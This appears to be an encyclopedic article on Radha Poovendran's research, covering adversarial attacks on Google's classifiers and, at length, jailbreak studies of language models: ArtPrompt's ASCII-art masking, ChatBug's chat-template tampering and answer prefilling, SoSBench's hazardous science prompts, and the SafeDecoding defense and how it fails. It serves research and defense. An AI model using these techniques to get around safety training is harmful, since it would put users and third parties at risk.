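# Radha Poovendran on jailbreak attacks and decoding-time defenses for language models

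## Poovendran's career and the adversarial view of machine learning

Radha Poovendran is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle and the founding director of its Network Security Lab. He became known for his work on the security of wireless networks and of cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers control physical machinery. In 2017 he and his students applied the same methods to commercial machine-learning services, and later to large language models, the systems that power chatbots. The language-model work includes two attacks and a defense. The attack ArtPrompt exploits models' trouble with text drawn as a picture, and the attack BadChain plants hidden behavior through a model's written reasoning. The defense, SafeDecoding, steers a model toward refusal while it writes. Nearly all of this is joint work, and students often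 led it.

Poovendran founded the lab in 2001, according to *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool...* (2017), a news story from his department, UW ECE. His University of Washington biography lists his research interests as wireless and sensor network security, adversarial modeling, privacy in public wireless networks and cyber-physical security, with no mention of language models. His listed projects include work on intruders who stay hidden in a network for long periods and on the messaging standard that connects a car's electronics. He chaired the department from January 2015 to December 2019, and in 2023 he became the university's lead for the ACTION Institute, a research program on AI for network defense, according to UW ECE's *Professor Radha Poovendran to be UW lead for NSF-funded ACTION Institute* (2023).

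Engineers usually test a machine-learning model on inputs drawn from the same source as its training data and report its average performance. That works well enough when nobody is trying to make the model fail. In network security somebody usually is, so researchers ask what an intelligent opponent looking for the worst possible input could do. The answer depends on the opponent's means, so security work starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, someone who can jam a radio signal from across the street poses a different problem from an insider who holds the encryption keys, and a defense against one may do nothing against the other.

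### The 2017 attacks on Google's services

On February 27, 2017, Poovendran and three colleagues posted a paper on how to fool Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, had opened a demonstration website for the service four days earlier. Jigsaw had trained the model on comments rated by panels of ten people, and The New York Times planned to use the scores as a first pass over its readers' comments.

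In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) assume an attacker who wants an abusive comment to get a low toxicity score while people can still read the abuse. The attacker knows nothing about the model's design or training data and can only submit text and see the score, as any visitor to the website could. Adding one letter to an insult cut the score of a comment about climate change from 84% to 20%. Across nine sample comments from Jigsaw's website, small misspellings and stray punctuation lowered scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. An alteration that worked in one comment tended to work in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of alterations and skip most of the trial and error.

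The service also made the opposite error. When the researchers negated the insults, so that the comments no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The two results suggest that the score depended much more on certain words than on what the sentence meant.

Hossein Hosseini, the doctoral student who led the study, pointed out in a University of Washington news release that a filter has two error rates, one for missed detections and one for false alarms. The team proposed checking spelling before the scoring step, which would catch many altered words but might raise the number of false alarms. Training the model on altered words, another proposal, would also help, though no training set could cover every variant. The team also suggested temporarily blocking users after repeated failures, since an attacker needs many attempts to find a change that works. The tradeoff between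 missed detections and false alarms also applies to language models, since one that refused every request would never give a harmful answer but would be useless.

Nine hand-picked comments are enough to prove that the weakness existed, but not to show how often the attack would work on ordinary comments, which Hosseini and colleagues did not estimate. They also found Perspective somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so an attacker had to search for changes that worked.

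Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, resubmitted the altered comments and found that Perspective now gave them high toxicity scores. Their paper went online in May 2025, but it grew out of a class project and its web references date from 2019 or earlier, so they probably ran the check around 2019. Perspective was still vulnerable to new typos, which moved 31.2% of the posts in a collection of hateful tweets out of the toxic band. The best combination of changes moved 86.8%.

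An attack success rate like this is the share of attempts that a study counts as successful, so it depends on how the study defines success. The 86.8% includes posts that Perspective could not score at all after the changes; without them the figure is about 80%. Kahu and Ahuja also did not formally test whether people could still understand the altered posts; they relied on the unanimous opinion of their classmates.

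Perspective meanwhile became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorts 223 papers by how they used the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, for instance by labeling outputs as toxic, and another 29 used it to filter training data. Any blind spot in Perspective could carry over into those results. Researchers will soon need a replacement, because the service will be active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

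Hosseini, Baicen Xiao and Poovendran tested two more Google services that spring. The first labels the contents of videos. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (2017), they inserted a still image into a video once every two seconds, or one frame in 50 at a typical frame rate. They paired each of three sample videos with each of four images, and in all twelve pairings the service's most confident label described the inserted image, with confidence between 89% and 99%. In one case, UW ECE reported, the service labeled a video about animals as being about an Audi. Inserting one image per second also changed the labels for the individual scenes. The service presumably analyzed only a sparse sample of frames, but the team could not inspect it to confirm this.

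The second service labels still images. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added impulse noise, which sets a random share of the pixel values to their minimum or maximum. They started at 5% noise and added five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average over 100 images, and 35% was enough for all of them. Stopping the service from detecting faces took more noise, an average of 23.8% over 40 photographs. Because the noise was random, the attacker needed no knowledge of the model and almost no computation, and a faulty camera could cause similar errors by accident.

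Applying a standard noise filter before sending an image to the service mostly restored the original labels. This was encouraging, but Hosseini and colleagues tested the filter only on the kinds of noise it was built to remove. An attacker who knew about the filter would try something else. Two years later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described a service that had become more robust to altered inputs but still mislabeled rotated images.

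With Mayoore Jaiswal, the same team also tested a network on traffic sign images with inverted brightness. The network's accuracy fell from 98.54% to 12.66%, while people's accuracy fell only from 98.48% to 97.31% (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*). In a follow-up, *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) cut another network's accuracy to 5.7% by shifting the colors of ordinary photographs.

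### From classifiers to language models

Google's services returned scores and labels, while a language model produces text one token at a time. A token is the smallest unit of text a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding uses those probabilities to choose one. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer.

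Developers put chatbots through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Like the misspelled insult, it changes the form of a text and keeps its meaning. Perspective's attackers only needed people to understand the comment, and it helped them if the machine could not interpret it. A jailbreak has to get past the refusal with a request the model can still interpret, because otherwise the model cannot answer it.

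Threat models for language models vary more widely too. Some attackers can only type into a chat window. Others have a copy of the model and can inspect its probabilities or change how it runs, and some can tamper with the training data. Hosseini and colleagues had already raised this last possibility for Perspective, whose website let visitors submit corrections to the scores. If the model learned from those corrections, an attacker could train it to score certain phrases as harmless.

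Measuring success is also harder because the output is free text. One study may count every reply that does not contain a refusal as a success, while another may count only replies that provide what the attacker asked for. Many researchers therefore add a harmfulness score, for which a judge model, itself a language model, rates each response from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). If a model agrees to help and then writes nonsense, its reply raises the attack success rate under the looser count but should receive a low harmfulness score.

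### Public statements

Poovendran's best-documented public remarks date from the Google studies. In the University of Washington release on Perspective, he said that developers generally design machine-learning systems for benign settings, but that in real use the systems are "susceptible to intelligent subversion or attacks". He added that deploying such a system in a hostile environment "can have devastating consequences". This was a prediction, since the experiments produced wrong scores and labels on demonstration websites. In the same release, he described work on machine learning as an expansion of the lab's usual research on the foundations of cybersecurity.

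When the ACTION Institute launched in 2023, Poovendran described plans to use AI for defense. The institute is a five-year, $20 million project with money from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM. Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, directs it. It aims to build AI agents that learn to protect computer networks together with human experts. Poovendran and his colleague Sewoong Oh took on modeling the contest between these agents and their attackers, including cases where the defender knows little about how the attacker behaves. Poovendran told UW ECE that they would give the agents "a powerful mechanism for reasoning about adversarial engagement", which would enable the agents to work with people to defend systems under complex attack. The ACTION Institute's *Radha Poovendran* page lists him as a member of its executive committee.

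Web and news searches turn up no interview or talk in which Poovendran addresses extinction risk, a pause in AI development or AI regulation.

### The lab's wider program

The lab also works on AI problems that do not involve attackers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) sped up learning with an extra reward signal and proved that it does not distract the program from its original task, in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct, and a small model that catches such mistakes raised pass rates by up to 10%. *KodCode* (2025) is a dataset of 447,000 programming questions with solutions and tests, and models fine-tuned on it beat strong coding models of early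 2025. Two other projects studied models that learn from other models' answers. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared twenty teacher models across five base models and found that larger teachers were not reliably better. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to three billion parameters do not consistently gain from long chains of thought or larger teachers, and learn more from a mixture of long and short reasoning. The lab also contributed to a set of 1,000 logic puzzles with researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and Stanford. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on these puzzles drops steeply as they grow. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of them, though this score is from early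 2025 and reflects a much older generation of models.

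## Jailbreaks and the gaps in safety training

Safety training relies on examples of harmful requests, but no set can cover every way of asking. Three projects from Poovendran's lab study what the examples miss. ArtPrompt changes how a word looks, ChatBug alters the markers around a conversation, and SoSBench uses questions that refer to hazards by their technical names.

### ArtPrompt

*ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training treats the meaning of text as carried only by its words. But text can also carry meaning through its layout, as in ASCII art, the pictures that people on internet forums make from typed characters. A word drawn this way might consist only of asterisks and spaces, which mean nothing when read in order. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may therefore fail to recognize one when the word that reveals the harm is drawn. If the model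 can still work out what the user wants, it may answer.

The attack replaces the word most likely to cause a refusal with an ASCII art version and leaves the rest of the request in plain text. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model messages. The paper went online in February 2024 and appeared that August at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, with the same main results.

To measure how well models read such text, the team built a benchmark called the Vision-in-Text Challenge. One part has 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits in 234 fonts, and the other has 8,000 drawings of strings of two to four characters. GPT-4 did best on both parts but identified only 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the strings. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2 identified between 1% and 14% of the single characters and less than 1% of the strings. Random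 guessing would get about 5.6% of the single characters right, since the prompt told the model whether to expect a letter or a digit. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

Jiang and colleagues then tried the attack on five models from 2023, using 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness, and an attempt counted as a success only if the response scored 5. ArtPrompt succeeded 52% of the time on average. The next best method was PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. It succeeded 28% of the time, and asking directly worked 1% of the time. ArtPrompt's rate was 20% on Llama 2, 32% on GPT-4, 52% on Claude 2, 76% on Gemini and 78% on GPT-3.5.

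Most of ArtPrompt's lead over PAIR comes from Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. No other attack had a success rate above 4% on Claude 2. On GPT-4, ArtPrompt beat PAIR by 32% to 30%, a difference of one instruction out of 50, and on Llama 2 two other attacks did better than ArtPrompt. ArtPrompt's 52% average comes from a setup that could use several fonts, and with only the most successful font the average was 36%.

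The team also tested three existing defenses. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text left the average attack success rate at 50%, and splitting the input into different tokens left it at 52%. Paraphrasing the prompt before it reached the model worked best but still left the average at 39%. It cut the rate on Claude 2 from 52% to 8%, while the rate on Llama 2 rose from 20% to 30%. With 50 instructions per model, that rise could be chance, but there is no sign that paraphrasing helped Llama 2.

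### How models act on text they can barely read

If a model cannot read the drawn word, it is not obvious how it can help with the request. Jiang and colleagues' answer is that the rest of the request is in plain text, so the model can often guess the word from context, much as a person can guess a smudged word in a letter. A partial reading may help too. GPT-3.5 almost never got a whole string right, but on average it matched about half of the characters in it. (This is an odd result, since it recognized fewer than 14% of the characters when they appeared alone.)

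The attack's success also depends on the font. The team picked fonts that all the models could read relatively well, so the benchmark's averages understate how readable the attack prompts were. With less readable fonts, the average success rate fell from 52% to 38%. Arranging the letters vertically cut it to 31%, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that this layout makes it harder for models to determine what the prompt says. Gemini was an exception, with a drop of only two percentage points.

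The attack worked better when the art was easier to read, which casts doubt on the idea that it works because models read badly. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-3.5 on part of the benchmark, and its accuracy on single characters rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. The share of its answers with a harmfulness score of 5 fell only from 72% to 64%. If misreading were the main cause, the drop should have been much larger. The model probably learned to read drawn letters without learning to refuse what they spelled. Jiang and colleagues suggest including such text in safety training, but they did not test this.

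Later work also suggests that an attacker does not need to hide the word. In *ASCII Attack*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack that leaves the whole request readable. A judge model rated 62% of eleven open-weight models' responses to the attack harmful, compared with 42% of their responses to plain requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because at least one of the study's five judges disagreed with the majority on 62.9% of the responses to the attack.

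### Why GPT-4 seldom refused but often did little harm

GPT-4 failed to refuse 98% of the ArtPrompt prompts, yet only 32% of its answers were extremely harmful. The 98% includes every response without a phrase from a list of typical refusals, even if the model misread the drawn word and answered a harmless question. GPT-4's average harmfulness score was 3.38, so many of its answers fell between harmless and extremely harmful. The paper does not report how many of those answers resulted from misreading the word.

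Other attacks and models show the same gap. DeepInception, a rival attack in the ArtPrompt experiments, never drew a refusal from GPT-4, but it also never drew an extremely harmful answer. In *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers later ran ArtPrompt on Llama 2 with all 520 AdvBench instructions. The phrase list found no refusal in 73.1% of the responses, but a separate classifier judged only 5.77% of them harmful.

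Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, found that matching refusal phrases agreed with human labels 64% of the time, while a GPT-5 judge with detailed instructions agreed 85% of the time. The share of prompts that a model does not refuse is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm an attack could do.

### What newer models can read

All five models in the ArtPrompt experiments date from 2023, and their results are now out of date. Newer models read some ASCII art better. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) used 5,135 ASCII pictures of things such as birds and aircraft and asked models to choose one of four labels. Given only the text, GPT-3.5 got 39% right, GPT-5-mini 62% and GPT-4o 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5-mini got 77% when given the same art as an image.

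Reading drawn words exactly remains much harder. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested drawn strings as a way to tell people from bots. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did not get a single string completely right when given it as text. The strings had 7 to 15 characters, so this does not show that the models were worse than GPT-4, which had been tested on two to four characters. The prompt also asked for only the answer. Chong did not measure human performance, but *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people scored 94% on reasoning tasks with ASCII art and language models scored 8%.

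Jiang and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with ASCII art to training text that models interpret only through the meaning of words. Chong doubts that models have seen too little ASCII art, since it is common online, and suspects tokenization instead. A token can join several neighboring characters, so characters that line up vertically on the page may not line up for the model. Tokenization can't make the task impossible, at least for single characters, because training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to over 70%.

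Neither Luo and colleagues nor Chong tested whether models refuse harmful requests. A model that reads ASCII art better could more easily recognize the harmful word, but it could also more easily carry out the request. The reading scores therefore cannot show whether ArtPrompt would still work, and the 2024 success rates are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### ChatBug and the chat template

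ArtPrompt changes the text of a request, while ChatBug concerns the chat template around it. A chat model receives a conversation as a single run of tokens, and the template is a set of fixed markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Developers use the template during training, so the model learns both to help and to refuse within that format. But nothing in the model makes the user follow the format, so an attacker who can tamper with the markers, or put text in the space reserved for the model's reply, can often get past a refusal.

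Jiang and colleagues tested several variants of this attack on eight models, using all 520 AdvBench instructions. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled harmful. The last column uses the most successful variant for each model.

| Model | Plain request | ChatBug |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 95.2% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 36.4% |
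| Llama 3 | 0.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 48.1% |

Llama 3 never gave a harmful answer to a plain request, but it was far more vulnerable to the attack than its predecessor. Good results on ordinary requests are evidently a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the usual format. Still, refusals did not always depend on the exact markers. When the researchers gave Llama 3 other developers' templates, no more than 1.5% of its responses were harmful, although Vicuna's rate rose to 37.9%.

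The attacker has to know the template, which is often public, and be able to change the format. Users could not alter the markers through the Gemini and Claude interfaces, so the team could try only the variants that put text in the model's turn. A company that runs its own model can presumably block more of these attacks by controlling what users send, but it can't control what people send to a model they have downloaded and run themselves.

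Attackers can also exploit these weaknesses together. Combining ArtPrompt with a change to the template raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 5.77% to 94.0%, far more than either attack achieved alone.

The most effective countermeasure was adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to a model's training data. Before the team trained Vicuna this way, the variants in this test produced harmful responses up to 89.4% of the time. After 20 passes through the data, none exceeded 6.4%. The training also lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model converses and follows instructions, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues consider this drop of about 4% significant because it took Vicuna from roughly the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below that of the smallest. SafeDecoding, the lab's own defense, lowered the score more, to 5.93, and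 did not stop the attack.

The researchers trained and tested Vicuna on the same kinds of attack, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle a new kind. They expect that checking inputs and outputs for harmful content would work, but note that such checks slow responses and sometimes block harmless ones.

The lab has also used the template constructively in Magpie, a method for generating training data from aligned models. When a model receives only the part of the template before a user's message, it writes a plausible message itself, and the researchers can then collect both that message and the model's answer to it.

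### SoSBench and hazardous science

SoSBench tests whether models recognize danger that an expert would see in a scientific request but a general reader might miss. It has 3,000 prompts, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers started with substances and concepts that regulators and standards bodies list as hazardous. They added technical synonyms, such as a chemical formula in place of a familiar name, and used a language model to write varied requests using these terms.

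Jiang and colleagues gave the prompts to 26 models. They report the share of responses that violated a safety policy, as judged by GPT-5. Some of the results are below, with pharmacology listed separately because most models did worst there.

| Model | All domains | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 41.8% |
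| o3 | 23.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 85.0% |
| Grok 3 | 84.0% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The researchers note that GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero on AdvBench, where the harm in each request is explicit. This fits the idea that safety training works best on harm stated in familiar words. That limit is not permanent, though. GPT-5's rate is less than half of GPT-4.1's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 42.7% to 14.1% when it reasoned before answering. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

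The rates do not estimate how often a model would fail on hazardous questions in general, because the researchers dropped prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer from any of three smaller models, which removed many of the easy cases. The judge counts any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, so a high rate does not mean that the instructions would work. It also counts harmful content in a visible chain of thought, which puts DeepSeek-R1 at a disadvantage against models that hide their reasoning.

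Models with specialized scientific training were no safer. BioMistral, a small model for biology and medicine, had a rate of 91.5%. The researchers note that further training can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new material is about something else. The same effect may have hidden some of the benefit of teaching GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art.

Jiang and colleagues also combined the scientific requests with known jailbreaks, using a sample of 300 prompts. Three simple jailbreaks raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 28% to between 80% and 88%, but o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, stayed between 19% and 30%, close to its usual 23%. In a test of an attack that builds up to the request over several turns, o4-mini's rate rose from 25% to 94.7%, and the three other models that the team tried also ended above 90%.

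## SafeDecoding, a defense applied while the model writes

When a jailbreak works, the model could often still have refused. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the chatbot Vicuna is about to answer a jailbreak prompt. "Sure" is by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, are still among the top candidates. Their high ranking matters because a model gives every token some probability, even very unlikely ones. A defense that raised the probability of these refusal tokens at that moment could make the model refuse.

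SafeDecoding defends against jailbreaks during decoding, while most other defenses act before or after it. Input filters check or rewrite the prompt, and output filters check the finished answer. Retraining changes the model itself, which costs more and can weaken its other abilities. SafeDecoding leaves the original model unchanged but needs a second copy with extra training. Xu and colleagues presented the method at ACL in August 2024, the same conference as ArtPrompt.

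### How the method works

The second copy is the expert model, which the researchers fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. They collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm, and had the original model answer each one twice. They kept only the answers that GPT-4 recognized as explicit refusals. The expert therefore trains on at most 72 examples, which takes less than a minute. Using the original model's own refusals keeps the two models' wording similar. Otherwise they might share few likely tokens, and the method could choose words that make no sense together.

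When a user sends a request, both models rank the possible next tokens by probability. SafeDecoding takes the top *k* tokens from each list and keeps those that appear on both, using the smallest *k* that leaves at least *c* shared tokens. Each of these gets a score:

score = original + α × (expert − original)

Here "original" and "expert" are the probabilities that the two models assign to the token, and α sets the strength of the correction. The score equals the original model's probability when α is 0 and the expert's when α is 1. Xu and colleagues use α = 3 and *c* = 5. With α at 3, the score is three times the expert's probability minus twice the original's, so a token that is likely only under the original model gets a low score.

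The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Request | First token | Original | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Harmful | "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| Harmless | "Here" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Harmless | "To" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two models' probabilities differ sharply for the harmful request, and "Sorry" gets the highest score. They are nearly the same for the harmless one, so the original model's top word still scores highest, though the margin is small. If the expert had given "Here" 0.60 and "To" 0.30, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.50, and the answer would start with "To". That would probably do no harm here, but it shows why the expert's probabilities have to stay close to the original model's on ordinary requests.

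Probabilities can't be negative, so the scores still have to be converted. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalize the scores to add up to one. Dividing by the total would leave the negative score for the harmful request unchanged, since its two scores already add up to one. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest softmax, a standard function that turns any set of numbers into positive probabilities. If the two tokens in each example were the only candidates, softmax would give "Sorry" about 98%, "Here" only 55% and "To" 45%. These probabilities matter if the system uses them to pick tokens at random. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues always took the top token, so any normalization that keeps the order gives the same answer.

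SafeDecoding applies this procedure only to the first *m* tokens, with *m* = 2 in the paper, and the original model writes the rest. Earlier research had found that getting a model to begin with agreement is often enough to make it comply, and Xu and colleagues reasoned that a model that begins with a refusal should likewise keep refusing. Applying the procedure to every token would also be slow and could make ordinary answers too cautious.

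### Results on five open models

The researchers tested SafeDecoding against six attacks. PAIR was also used in the ArtPrompt experiments. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for prompts that work, DeepInception uses a ready-made prompt, SAP30 is a collection of partly machine-written prompts, and the sixth attack uses jailbreak templates that people had shared online. The table shows the attack success rate without and with SafeDecoding. An attack counts as successful if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a set list.

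| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Falcon | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 98% → 18% | 90% → 8% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 10% | 82% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 72% → 6% | 72% → 12% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 96% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 80% → 16% | 88% → 7% | 89% → 65% |
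| Templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 59% → 4% | 62% → 8% | 89% → 44% |

SafeDecoding's benefit is clearest on Vicuna, where none of the six rival defenses in the study brought DeepInception's success rate below 88%. A filter for improbable-looking text stopped GCG completely but had no effect on the other five attacks.

Llama 2 was already hard to jailbreak, so SafeDecoding had less room to improve its safety. Showing Llama 2 an example of a refusal in the prompt worked slightly better than SafeDecoding and stopped all six attacks, but it cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96. With SafeDecoding, the score was 6.07.

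Dolphin is a model whose developer deliberately removed its tendency to refuse, and SafeDecoding protected it much less. DeepInception still worked every time, and its average harmfulness score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. To get refusals for the expert's training, the researchers had to tell Dolphin to reject requests. This fits the idea behind the method, since a model that rarely considers refusing gives the defense little to amplify. (Three of Dolphin's results with the defense also come from attack prompts built for Llama 2, so those drops may partly reflect weaker attacks.)

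Combining the expert model with the original lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score only from 6.70 to 6.63. The expert model alone scored 3.46 because it often refused harmless requests, and it was also slightly worse at stopping attacks than the combination. Generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

Xu and colleagues call these losses negligible, including the 5% drop in Llama 2's MT-Bench score. But several of them treated a smaller drop as significant in the ChatBug paper.

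### Refusals that do not last

Counting refusal phrases is an especially weak way to measure this defense. SafeDecoding pushes the model to open with a refusal, but after the second token the original model writes alone again, with the jailbreak still in its input. If a response refuses and then helps anyway, it still counts as a failed attack. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, though they describe it as rare.

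The researchers also had GPT-4 rate how harmful each response was, which should catch these cases. On Vicuna, the ratings support the low success rates, since no attack averaged above 1.44 with SafeDecoding. On Guanaco, however, DeepInception had a success rate of 2% but a harmfulness score of 2.54, so many responses must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material.

SafeDecoding also requires access to token probabilities and a suitable expert model. A company can apply it to its own model, but a customer who receives only text cannot. Xu and colleagues reduced the work by training one expert on examples from several models. It protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as the models' own experts did. SafeDecoding doesn't restrain someone who downloads an open model and wants harmful answers, because that person can leave the defense off.

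A more serious gap is that the paper reports no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. An attacker who knew that SafeDecoding covers only the first two tokens could target the ones after them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work may lead to such attacks and propose choosing α and *m* at random, but they leave this for future work. Randomness would make the defense harder to predict, but it would not help if the jailbreak also worked on the expert model.

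### Tests by other researchers

Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, much like some of the ChatBug variants. With ten tokens supplied, the attack succeeded 33.0% of the time on Llama 2 without a defense and 33.9% with SafeDecoding. On Vicuna, the rate fell only from 68.2% to 64.6%. A judge model scored these responses, so the rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to shallow safety training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The answer has already started badly by the time SafeDecoding acts, and the expert has not learned to recover from that.

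The researchers also found drawbacks that MT-Bench scores do not reflect. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's rate of false refusals from 20.0% to 28.4% when a model judged the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when the researchers searched the answers for refusal phrases. Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.6% to 15.5%, although the two Llama 2 models lost only about one percentage point each.

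In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeDecoding on newer models against seven attacks. They measured the share of safe responses with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. SafeDecoding raised the average share only from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen2.5 and from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral. Against one attack on Qwen2.5, it lowered the share from 93.8% to 67.5%.

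These results are far weaker than those on Vicuna, and the attacks alone don't explain the difference. Even when the researchers sent Mistral plain harmful requests, SafeDecoding raised the share of safe responses only from 44.4% to 63.3%. The expert may have been poorly tuned for Mistral, or the model may have refused and then complied, which a classifier would count as harmful. Both outside studies propose competing defenses, so the researchers had less reason to find the best settings for SafeDecoding. But SafeDecoding's failure when an attacker supplies the start of the answer follows from its design, and better tuning of α would probably not fix it.

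### Defenses that keep watching

Wang and colleagues' own method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, stays active throughout the answer. It builds on speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens and a large one check them all at once. Their small model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, also serves as the safety expert because it was trained to stop a harmful answer that has already begun.

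The method tracks how often the system accepts the small model's drafts. On ordinary requests, the system usually accepts them, and the candidates are mostly tokens that both models rank highly, as in SafeDecoding. If the system rejects many drafts, the method treats the request as a possible jailbreak and considers the top tokens from either model, so refusal words stay available even when the large model ranks them low.

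When the attacker supplied ten tokens, this cut the success rate to 3.6% on Llama 2 and 10.9% on Vicuna. False refusals on Llama 2 rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, and generation took 8% to 29% less time per token than with no defense. However, the small model lowered the larger version of Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, from 32.3% to 26.5%. SafeDecoding was still slightly better at stopping GCG, PAIR and DeepInception on Vicuna.

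Jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after writing a harmful answer, which Zhao and colleagues take as another sign that the models still recognize harm. Their method, SafeProbing, checks for this recognition while the model is writing. At a random 20% of steps, it temporarily adds the start of a disclaimer to the unfinished answer and measures how likely a fine-tuned copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical." If that likelihood is high enough, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal.

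SafeProbing raised the average share of safe responses to 95.1% on Qwen2.5 and 98.2% on Mistral. The timing of the checks made a large difference. Against one attack on Qwen2.5, checking once after the complete answer gave 28.8% safe responses, while checking at 5% of the steps gave 93.1%. The extra training mattered less. The average for three of the attacks on Qwen2.5 was 93.1% with it and 90.3% without it. This is better evidence than the Vicuna example that a jailbroken model retains some ability to recognize harm. However, the attacks in these experiments were not designed to defeat the probe, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

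Other researchers have kept the safety expert but tried to reduce the compute it requires. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *SecDecoding*, compare two small models, one with extra safety training, and use the differences to steer a large one. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model*, combine an expert that takes little compute to train with a single neuron that acts as a gate. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds safety checks to speculative decoding and searches for a safe continuation when a jailbreak seems likely to produce a harmful one.

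### SafeChain and long reasoning

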